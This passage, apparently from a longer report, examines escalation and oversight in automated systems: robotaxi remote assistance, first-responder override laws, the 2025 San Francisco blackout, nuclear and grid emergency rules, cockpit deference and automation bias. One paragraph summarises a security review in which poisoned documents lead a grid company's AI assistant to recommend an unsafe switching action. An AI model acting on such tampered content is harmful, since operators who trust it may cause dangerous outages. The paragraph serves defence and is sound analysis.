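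NHTSA therefore opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

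### Correcting the machine and rejecting the human

The recall and the Austin case involve different safeguards. A person needs to be able to correct the software when it wrongly decides to set off, and the software needs to be able to reject the assistant's answer when she wrongly says "No". Improving one safeguard can weaken the other, since a car that is quick to reject bad advice will probably also reject some good advice.

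Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that cars send 1,000 requests, that the car's own plan is wrong in 100 of them, and that assistants give the right advice 98% of the time. Let a be the share of right advice that the software accepts when its own plan is wrong, and b the share of wrong advice that it accepts when its own plan is right. Assume too that if both are wrong, the car still makes an error. The number of errors left is then:

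E = 100 − 98a + 18b

The assistant has the right answer for 98 of the car's wrong plans. In the other 900 requests, the car has a good plan, but the assistant's advice is wrong 2% of the time, or in 18 cases.

| How the software treats advice | a | b | Errors left per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts all of it | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Checks it well | 0.95 | 0.20 | about 11 |
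| Rejects it too readily | 0.60 | 0.05 | about 42 |

A car that always followed its assistants' advice would do much better than one that ignored it, but 18 of its 20 remaining errors would be new ones, caused by advice that spoiled a good plan. The Austin case was this kind of error, if staying put counts as the car's plan. Good checks remove most of these errors, but overly strict checks do more harm than good because they also block advice that would have corrected the car.

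Outsiders cannot put real numbers into this formula. Markey's office asked how often remote staff intervene and how often they change a vehicle's plan, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. Motional reported that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. When asked about such events, Aurora repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks, which does not answer the question because wrong advice can also contribute to a crash.

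### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

The companies give three main reasons for keeping the software in charge. First, the car's sensors capture the street as it is now, while a remote assistant may be looking at a scene that has since changed. Second, delay affects remote driving far more than it affects advice. The third reason is security. Aurora says its trucks have no remote control for steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder can drive one from outside. Waymo says its cars can reject any guidance they classify as unsafe, which should limit what an attacker could do with a stolen account.

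The argument about delay is persuasive for remote driving. Markey's own report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. The report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous, and objects that each company has in effect set its own limit.

Markey's office also disputes Waymo's claim that network quality matters more than distance, noting that the delay is two-thirds longer for Waymo's overseas staff than for its American staff. Waymo replies that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Both observations can be true, and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stationary car waiting several seconds for an answer.

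The complaint about driving licences is more serious, because the assistants answer questions about American roads. Waymo trains its staff in the Philippines on local road rules and requires them to hold a Philippine licence. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's programme followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance, but the industry wrote that standard itself, and no federal rules yet cover these jobs. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

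Some of the risk of refusing outside control falls on people who never agreed to it. A driverless car that loses its connection or cannot resolve a problem is designed to come to a safe stop. Stopping usually protects the passengers, but the car may then block an ambulance. Robotaxis stood still in busy streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Tesla defends its remote driving partly because an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker.

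### What police and fire crews can order

By July 2026, NHTSA had found what it called a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) wrote that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It rejected the idea that these cases were rare, and noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail.

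The agency told the companies to focus on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers who left significant safety concerns unaddressed, but Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, points out that the demand specified no penalties. The demand also gave officers and firefighters no new powers. Only the states can grant those, and Texas and California have taken quite different approaches.

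The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to hold a state authorisation and file a plan for emergency crews. Texas began enforcing the authorisation requirement on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. California's main provision is section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces and which has applied since July 2026. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes the accompanying regulations.

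| What a crew or officer needs | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the company | The plan must explain how to contact a fleet support specialist | The company must respond within 30 seconds |
| To stop or move one car | The plan must explain how to remove and tow it safely | An override system lets police and firefighters immobilise the car or make it move |
| To keep the whole fleet away | No specific power in the bill | An official can tell the company to clear an area, and it must direct its fleet within two minutes |
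| To penalise a traffic violation | The citation goes to the authorisation holder | Police can cite the company |
| To get cars taken off the road | Officers can complain to the state | The state may restrict or suspend the company's permit |

In Texas, then, an officer mainly works through the company. She has to recognise whose car it is and know the instructions in that company's plan. *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a page from the Texas Department of Public Safety, lists 18 plans, including separate ones for different vehicles from the same company.

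An officer who thinks a car is dangerous can check its authorisation and file a complaint. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) says the department can act only if the vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. Passing a school bus might well qualify, but blocking an ambulance would qualify less clearly, because the car itself may not injure anyone.

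Even then, the Texas procedure is slow. The department must first give the company notice and a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company does not, the department issues a decision, which becomes final on the eleventh day if nobody contests it. A company can delay this to about twenty days by asking for a review. It can then request a hearing, and if none takes place within 60 days of the final determination, the authorisation automatically comes back into force. The department may suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but not for running a dangerous car. Cities cannot intervene, because the law bars them from regulating how automated vehicles operate.

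California gives crews much more direct power. A firefighter who can immobilise the car is a blocking set on her own, in the sense used for the wastewater works, if she can reach the car and knows how the override works. The law requires manufacturers to train police and firefighters to use it. A company must certify that it complies before the state will renew its permit or let it expand where its cars may operate.

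Emergency dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can clear an area of robotaxis using any common means of communication, and a street address is enough to identify the place, according to the definitions on Counsel Stack. The official who clears the area sets how long cars must stay away and can extend the time. Companies and other interested parties objected that the state's draft regulations went further than the statute, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department rewrote one definition to match the statute.

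The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so it does not guarantee an empty street. A car at 25 mph covers more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes and could reach a fire before the company tells it to keep away. The companies' security concern also applies here, because an override that thousands of police officers and firefighters can use is harder to protect than a tool for a few certified employees. A company that receives an order to clear an area also has little time to check that it is genuine.

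Penalties may do less than these direct powers. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations might motivate it. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state has since gone further and will fine companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A car that blocked a fire engine for twenty minutes would not reach that threshold, so the crew's best protection would still be the override, if they could get to it.

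## Escalation paths: who is asked, how long it takes, and what happens if nobody answers

A fire crew that cannot move a stalled robotaxi has to ask the company for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Many of the cars had stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests to remote assistants, who could not keep up. Waymo had staff authorized to handle both the calls and the cars' requests, but too few were available.

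### The six parts of an escalation path

Each part of an escalation path can fail while the others work.

| Part | What it settles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When a person or a program must ask | Confidently wrong software never asks, or overcautious software swamps the people who answer |
| Recipient | Who decides | The rules name nobody, or the named person is busy, out of reach or lacks the authority |
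| Information | What the recipient learns | The message leaves out the fact that matters most |
| Time limit | How long to wait for an answer | There is no limit, or it runs past the last useful moment |
| Default | What happens without an answer | The designers chose it with a different situation in mind |
| Return of the decision | How the answer takes effect | It arrives late, goes to the wrong place or no longer fits the situation |

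Before the Überlingen collision, the controller in Karlsruhe knew whom to ask but could not get through by phone. At the Formosa plant in Delaware, the control room operator could be reached but did not see which reactor the cleaning operator opened.

Power companies try to decide in advance who will handle an escalation. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* how an overloaded line can involve several control centres, field teams and neighbouring grids. Operating rules name a lead operator, for example by region or by passing the matter up to management. In air traffic management, the final decision also usually rests with one supervisor or controller, however many organisations contribute. This prevents arguments about who decides, but a long telephone call can make that person unavailable and hold up the escalation unless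 the rules name a deputy.

### The last useful moment to ask

Mussi and colleagues also give a way to set the time limit. Every decision has a "Last Time To Decide", the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Someone who has to ask first must also allow for the time an answer takes, including any time on hold:

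last time to ask = last time to decide − time to get an answer

Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect automatically in 15 minutes. Changing the output of two power stations would relieve it but takes 8 minutes, so somebody has to decide by minute 7. If a supervisor normally takes 4 minutes to answer, the operator must call by minute 3. If she notices the overload at minute 5, she has to decide for herself, because the remaining two minutes are too short to consult the supervisor.

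One organisation may need several escalation paths. Railway controllers often have only minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure, but up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. A rule that sent both decisions to the same manager would suit only the rerouting decision.

### Wait, stop or proceed

If nobody answers, a system can keep waiting, stop and move to a safer state, or proceed with its own plan.

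| Setting | Wait | Stop | Proceed | Usually the safest default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robotaxi at a dark traffic light | Stay at the junction | Pull over and end the trip | Cross as at a four-way stop | Wait briefly, then pull over if there is room |
| An overloaded power line | Leave it overloaded | Disconnect it | Carry out the planned relief | Proceed while there is time, then disconnect |
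| An AI agent about to delete customer records | Hold the request | Cancel it | Delete them | Wait, since a delay costs little |
| An airliner with a collision advisory | Fly on | Not possible | Follow the advisory | Proceed |

The choice depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the system's plan is wrong, H the harm from carrying out a wrong plan, and W the harm from holding up a right one. Proceeding is the better default if:

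p × H < (1 − p) × W

A hypothetical car is right 98% of the time about whether it can cross. In made-up units of harm, a wrong crossing counts as 1,000 and a needless wait as 5. Proceeding causes an average harm of 20 and waiting causes 4.9, so the car should wait. But if two hundred cars wait at once, they may block ambulances and one another. If that raises the harm of each needless wait to 40, waiting causes an average harm of 39.2, and proceeding becomes the better default even though no individual car has changed its behaviour.

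A blackout could also make crossing more dangerous, since human drivers behave erratically at dark junctions. If the car were wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss would be 50 for proceeding and 38 for waiting. Neither default would be good, so designers would do better to give the car a third option, such as leaving the junction by a clear side road.

### When everyone asks at once

A path that works for one question can fail when hundreds arrive together. Take 70 remote assistants, about the number Waymo has on duty, and assume that each request takes 30 seconds. Each assistant handles two requests a minute, so together they handle 140. If 160 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute:

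backlog after t minutes = (160 − 140) × t

wait for a new request = backlog ÷ 140

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 4.3 minutes for an assistant. All the assistants are working at full speed, and demand exceeds their capacity by only a seventh. If requests then fell back to 140 a minute, the backlog would stay at 600. To clear it in ten minutes, the company would have to cut new requests to 80 a minute, half the peak rate.

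Waits lengthen sharply even before demand reaches 140, because requests arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. For requests that arrive at random and vary in length in the way telephone calls are often assumed to, queueing theory gives:

average wait = probability that every assistant is busy ÷ spare capacity

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity in use | Average wait with 70 assistants | Average wait for one assistant alone at the same load |
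|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 80% | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 126 | 90% | 1 second | 4.5 minutes |
| 133 | 95% | 5 seconds | 9.5 minutes |
| 137.2 | 98% | 17 seconds | 24.5 minutes |
| 138.6 | 99% | 39 seconds | 49.5 minutes |

At 80% of capacity, 14 assistants are free on average, so they can take a burst of requests. At 99%, usually nobody is free, and the team can handle only 1.4 extra requests a minute, so a queue of 20 takes about 14 minutes to clear. A large shared team copes far better than one person working alone, such as the only supervisor in a control room.

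But managers of a large team also get little warning before it is overwhelmed. At 90% of capacity, the average wait is only one second, but a rise in demand of just over a ninth is enough to overwhelm the team. The waits in the table are also based on requests arriving independently, whereas a power cut can make hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

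| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

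Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait until somebody answers. With many other requests, the car keeps driving and resolves the question itself. From about 5 pm the answers took longer than usual, and some cars stood waiting at junctions on already congested streets.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody retrieved it manually.

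Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, other people's erratic driving and congestion from the power cut, as well as those at dark traffic lights. It also argued that nobody can be certain whether a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. Some of the cars that staff retrieved were parked out of the way. These are fair points, so the filing does not show how many junctions Waymo's cars blocked.

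SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a March 2026 hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That must be the number of stops, not vehicles, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. But its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentages.

Waymo's representative said at a regulatory conference in January that stalled vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). SFCTA counted at least three. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can be fatal, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

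Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline partly supports him, because the lights had been dark for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. But engineers had designed the cars to ask for confirmation and wait indefinitely for it. Waymo said the cars recognised dark traffic lights correctly in the vast majority of cases, so many of the questions in the queue were probably unnecessary.

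Waymo's corrections mainly concern the trigger. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights. In the invented example above, 100 requests would be waiting if the alert came after five minutes, compared with 1,100 if the company reacted after 55 minutes. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. It told the hearing that it had adjusted the driving software, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by urgency. The filing mentions no change to the default of waiting for an answer.

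Outsiders cannot check whether these measures are enough, because Waymo refused to say at the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. It also told the commission that the episode raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rule-making.

### The mayor's telephone call

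The surge in requests also slowed the hotline for first responders, according to Waymo. The city's calls to the company were therefore delayed at the same time as the cars' requests to their assistants. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo himself after he heard that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)). A city official told the hearing that he reached the company's executives "pretty immediately".

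The mayor's call was useful, but it worked because of his position. A firefighter beside a stalled car knows more about the obstruction than the mayor does, but she doesn't have an executive's number. A post for Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, describes local officials as often among the best informed "and yet least empowered actors in this field". It calls for emergency plans that account for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. If the power cut had also taken down every wireless network, the cars could not have received any answers.

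California's 30-second limit for answering first responders, in force since July 2026, covers the hotline but not the queue of cars. On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles were again involved in gridlock, this time during San Francisco's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state for common standards for major events and emergencies. A remedy designed for traffic-light outages may not help much with crowds and closed roads.

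### Emergency decisions in nuclear control rooms

Letting staff act without waiting for an answer is the surest way to avoid a queue. American nuclear plants operate under licences that set detailed limits, such as which safety equipment must be in service. In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from them. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the departure must be a reasonable action that is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that would protect the public adequately or equally well can be "immediately apparent". Staff therefore do not have to prove that no alternative within the licence exists, which could take hours.

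Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The senior operator works at the plant and does not need the regulator's permission. The rule covers departures from written limits rather than from a computer's advice, but it addresses the same problem, that a rule written in advance may be wrong for the emergency at hand.

The words "as a minimum" caused some doubt about who decides when a manager is present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed this in a 2008 draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, and issued the final version that October, according to its *Regulatory Issue Summaries*. In the draft, the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement.

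This path is well designed in one respect. If a manager is there, she decides, and if nobody more senior is available, the senior operator decides without waiting. But it also lets someone who has never qualified to run the reactor overrule a qualified operator. A template for plants' security plans avoided this by having the highest-ranking official obtain a senior operator's approval. The NRC accepts that arrangement but doesn't require it. The drawback is that either person can then block an urgent action.

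Under the regulation's separate rule for national security emergencies, the need to depart from the licence comes from the national command authority through the NRC. The plant's staff cannot declare such an emergency themselves.

People may still hesitate to use an emergency power if they expect punishment afterwards. According to an NRC record of the vote approving the original proposal, before the rule became final in 1983, Commissioner Roberts noted that the agency should carefully consider the circumstances before taking enforcement action. This was sensible, but it was only one commissioner's comment and gave operators no immunity.

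Newer rules extend the same emergency power to other kinds of reactor and operator. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also covers reactors that adjust their output to demand on the grid. It requires that any demand that could challenge the plant's safety can be refused immediately, but the refusal doesn't have to come from a human. An operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with cautious settings can refuse it.

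### Cutting power without asking

Grid operators sometimes have to shed load, which means disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the network running. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Its standard *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". The operator must inform the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, of anything that could result in an emergency, but this clause does not require it to ask for approval first.

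The standard also restricts how long an operator can deliberate, because the operator may not exceed certain critical limits for longer than the time set for each one. If two sets of limits differ, the operator must follow the stricter one, so staff don't have to work out which figure is right while a line heats up.

Companies that receive an operating instruction must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They cannot refuse just because they consider the instruction unnecessary. If they cannot comply, they must tell the transmission operator.

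In this standard, however, a "transmission operator" is a company. The company's own procedures largely determine whether the person at the desk may cut power without calling a manager. The standard does require companies to give control room staff authority over one matter, planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring, control and communication equipment. That authority might have helped the Zurich controller on the night of the Überlingen collision.

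In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri led to the largest controlled load shedding in American history. MRO, which oversees reliability in part of the central United States and Canada, reports that staff in its region quickly worked out how much power to cut and for how long, passed on the instructions and carried them out. It credits frequent drills for this. MRO acknowledges that the storm came with considerable warning, so the episode is weaker evidence of how staff would handle a sudden failure. After the storm, regulators adopted a stricter emergency standard, EOP-011-4, which also covers automatic load shedding. Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* describes the standard as a current enforcement priority.

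### What it costs to decide in advance

Pre-delegated authority lets operators act without asking, but two operators facing the same overload may then act differently, and a neighbouring company cannot plan around a decision it does not expect. The person on the spot also sees less of the network. Mussi and colleagues point out that a local change to a busy railway timetable can affect the whole network for some time. A dispatcher who fixes a local delay may therefore cause a larger one elsewhere.

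The power can also be misused, or become routine like the interlock bypasses at Bayer's plant.

A simple comparison shows when escalation is worthwhile. Suppose a front-line operator decides correctly 90% of the time. Her supervisor, who sees more, is right 97% of the time but answers in time in only 60% of cases, and a late answer counts as a failure.

| Rule | Right decision in time |
|---|---|
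| The operator must wait for the supervisor | 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 58% |
| The operator decides alone | 90% |
| The operator asks, then decides alone if no answer comes in time | (0.60 × 0.97) + (0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 94% |

Requiring the operator to wait for the supervisor would do as well as letting the operator decide only if the supervisor answered in time in about 93% of cases. The combined rule does best with these figures. It resembles the NRC's rule, under which a more senior person decides if one is available. The combined rule works only if the operator has a decision ready by the last moment it can be made, and stops waiting then. It would do worse if operators took the supervisor's silence as approval, or stopped thinking about the problem once they had passed it on.

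### Actions too fast for anyone to review

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four forms of oversight for infrastructure such as power, water and transport. Software may act without routine human involvement where people are too slow to respond, as when it balances a grid within milliseconds. Where a system is stable, a supervisor watches and can interrupt. For decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service, the software must wait for a person's approval. In a crisis, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the software works within them.

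People have to contest the fastest automated actions before they happen. An engineer who thinks a program will disconnect too many customers must object when her company sets the program's limits, because she cannot object during the event. The role that sets the limits therefore has more power over these actions than the role that monitors the program.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between these forms, and acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. They propose that people approve each step in restoring service, but a large failure may require many approvals at once. Without enough qualified staff, these could form a queue like the one in San Francisco. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test how many decisions a control room can handle.

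Asking a human may also not help if she receives the same corrupted information as the machine. In an example from *SoK*, a review of security risks (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an attacker tampers with the documents that a grid company's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what the AI system can reach and change, keeping a way to reverse its actions, and measuring the time from detecting a failure to containing it.

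Software can also do more than allow or refuse an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an AI agent that works on a company's records: pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its powers, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what it has done. Narrowing is especially useful while a question is unanswered. For example, an agent could keep reading customer accounts but lose the ability to change them.

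In Tallam's design, an action does not go ahead unless every relevant control confirms it. This default suits an office, where a late change to a record rarely hurts anybody, but it would be dangerous for software that has to relieve an overloaded power line. The core of the program decides in a few millionths of a second, so the automatic check adds almost no delay, but any action the system escalates to a person has to wait until that person is free. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with working agents.

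## Rank, teams and the decision to object

An escalation path only helps if somebody uses it. People who notice a fault may have the right and the time to object, yet say nothing because a superior has already decided. Others never notice the fault because they rely on the machine or assume that a colleague is checking it. A reminder to speak up may help employees who are nervous about objecting, but it does little for those who have seen nothing wrong.

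### Deference to a superior

Much of the evidence about deference comes from airline cockpits, because the ranks are clear and recorders preserve what people said. The captain is in command, the first officer is the second pilot, and whichever is not flying monitors the other. An "authority gradient" is a difference in standing that can make a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one.

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had found the crew partly at fault. It identified 302 errors, of which 70, spread across 31 of the accidents, were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. First officers made 54 of these failures. In 53 of the 70 cases, the board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

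| Type of error | Errors | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to a wrong value, such as the wrong altitude | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing an unstable landing | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

Captains made 49 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, suggests why first officers find these errors hard to challenge. Nobody can argue about a switch that should be on, but a first officer who questions a decision may seem to be questioning the captain's authority. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were also failures to act. When a captain keeps descending but should abandon the landing, the first officer has no clear cue to speak and may wait, hoping the captain will correct the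 mistake. An operator has the same difficulty when software carries on after it should have stopped.

The study cannot show how much of this was deference, because investigators could not tell whether a first officer had missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet. Inexperience is a competing explanation, since more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. The captain was flying in over 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, but the board drew no conclusion from this.

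Asking crews directly avoids part of the problem. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline, who reported staying silent half the times when they could have spoken up about safety. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog's collection of aviation reading, reproduces the figures by rank, including those for pursers (chief flight attendants).

| Rank | How often they spoke up | Commonest reason for silence in one remembered case | Feared punishment in that case |
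|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 87% | Damaging a relationship (53%) | 0% |
| First officer | 31% | Damaging a relationship (43%) | 23% |
| Purser | 28% | Conflict between efficiency and safety (70%) | 67% |
| Flight attendant | 58% | Punishment (81%) | 81% |

The captains' figure is hardly comparable with the others because captains have no superior on board. Low rank alone does not explain the pattern, since pursers spoke up less often than the attendants they supervise. This may be because an attendant can take a concern to the purser, who then has to take it to the cockpit. *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems*, a 2014 study of 1,490 aircrew by the same researchers, found that pursers' willingness to speak to the other team was linked to how safe they felt speaking within their own.

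A third of first officers said they had kept quiet because speaking up seemed futile. Recordings suggest they were sometimes right. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 14,128 turns of conversation from 172 cockpit transcripts. Somebody raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. Crews listened less well to junior members than to captains, and in 33 accidents they repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns. On one cargo flight, the flight engineer's objections failed to change the outcome, as the copilot's had over Überlingen. He warned twice about low airspeed while his colleagues were looking for a light near the runway, and the aircraft stalled.

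These results and the survey measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A crew that makes one remark about bad weather counts as having raised a hazard, even if it says nothing about the decision that causes the crash. The transcripts also come only from accidents, so they leave out objections that prevented one.

More recent surveys suggest that the problem persists. Travel Tomorrow reports that Ghent University found in 2014 that 82% of European pilots felt able to adapt instructions for safety reasons, but only 50% did by 2025. About 30% were sometimes reluctant to take safety decisions because they feared for their careers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europe’s air safety at risk amid cost-cutting and staff pressures, study warns*. This is fear of the employer more than of the captain, and it affects captains too.

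### Reliance on the machine

People may accept a wrong output even when they aren't afraid of anyone. Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

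Skitka's team gave 80 students a computer task that resembled flying. They had to track a target, watch gauges and press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right.

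Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so knowing that it made mistakes evidently did not lead them to check it.

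Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Reliance is hard to correct because it helps most of the time. An employer who looks only at the total score would see an improvement and could miss that staff had almost stopped catching one kind of error.

Professional training does not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET at Georgetown University, uses differences between Airbus and Boeing cockpits to argue that interface design can bias even highly trained pilots. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. An operator may therefore give an investigator an honest but incorrect account of why she accepted an output.

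### Reliance on a colleague to check

Adding a second person may not make a team better at catching automation errors. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person student crews with students working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not reported, and just as likely to follow wrong instructions that other information contradicted. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues studied professional pilots and again found that a second crew member did not solve the problem.

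This may be partly because people put in less effort when they share a task. Dietlind Cymek tested this in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which participants supervised automation in a simulated control room. Those who believed a second person was monitoring the same automation checked it less than those who worked alone.

A machine can have the same effect as a colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot.

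Both groups examined almost the whole of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high, but the people working with the robot apparently paid less attention to what they were looking at. A supervisor watching them, or an auditor checking how long they spent on each board, would have found nothing wrong.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the benefit of a second checker can disappear. One person who catches 80% of errors misses 20%. Two such people, working independently, would both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose that a tenth of all errors are invisible to both because they look at the same faulty display, and that each catches only 60% of errors because the other is there. Each then catches two-thirds of the visible errors, so the share that both miss is:

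0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 0.2

| Arrangement | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| One checker who catches 80% | 20% |
| Two independent checkers who each catch 80% | 4% |
| The same two, with a tenth of errors hidden from both | 11% |
| Two who each relax to 60%, with nothing hidden from both | 16% |
| Two who each relax to 60%, with a tenth hidden from both | 20% |

The last pair does no better than one person and costs twice as much. An organisation may do even worse if it relies on the 4% figure and drops another safeguard.

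### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. At each battery, an officer and an assistant sit at consoles in a truck-mounted cabin, while a tactical director at battalion headquarters can give orders to several batteries. The crew must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at anything it classifies as a qualifying threat unless someone stops it.

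On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, established that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

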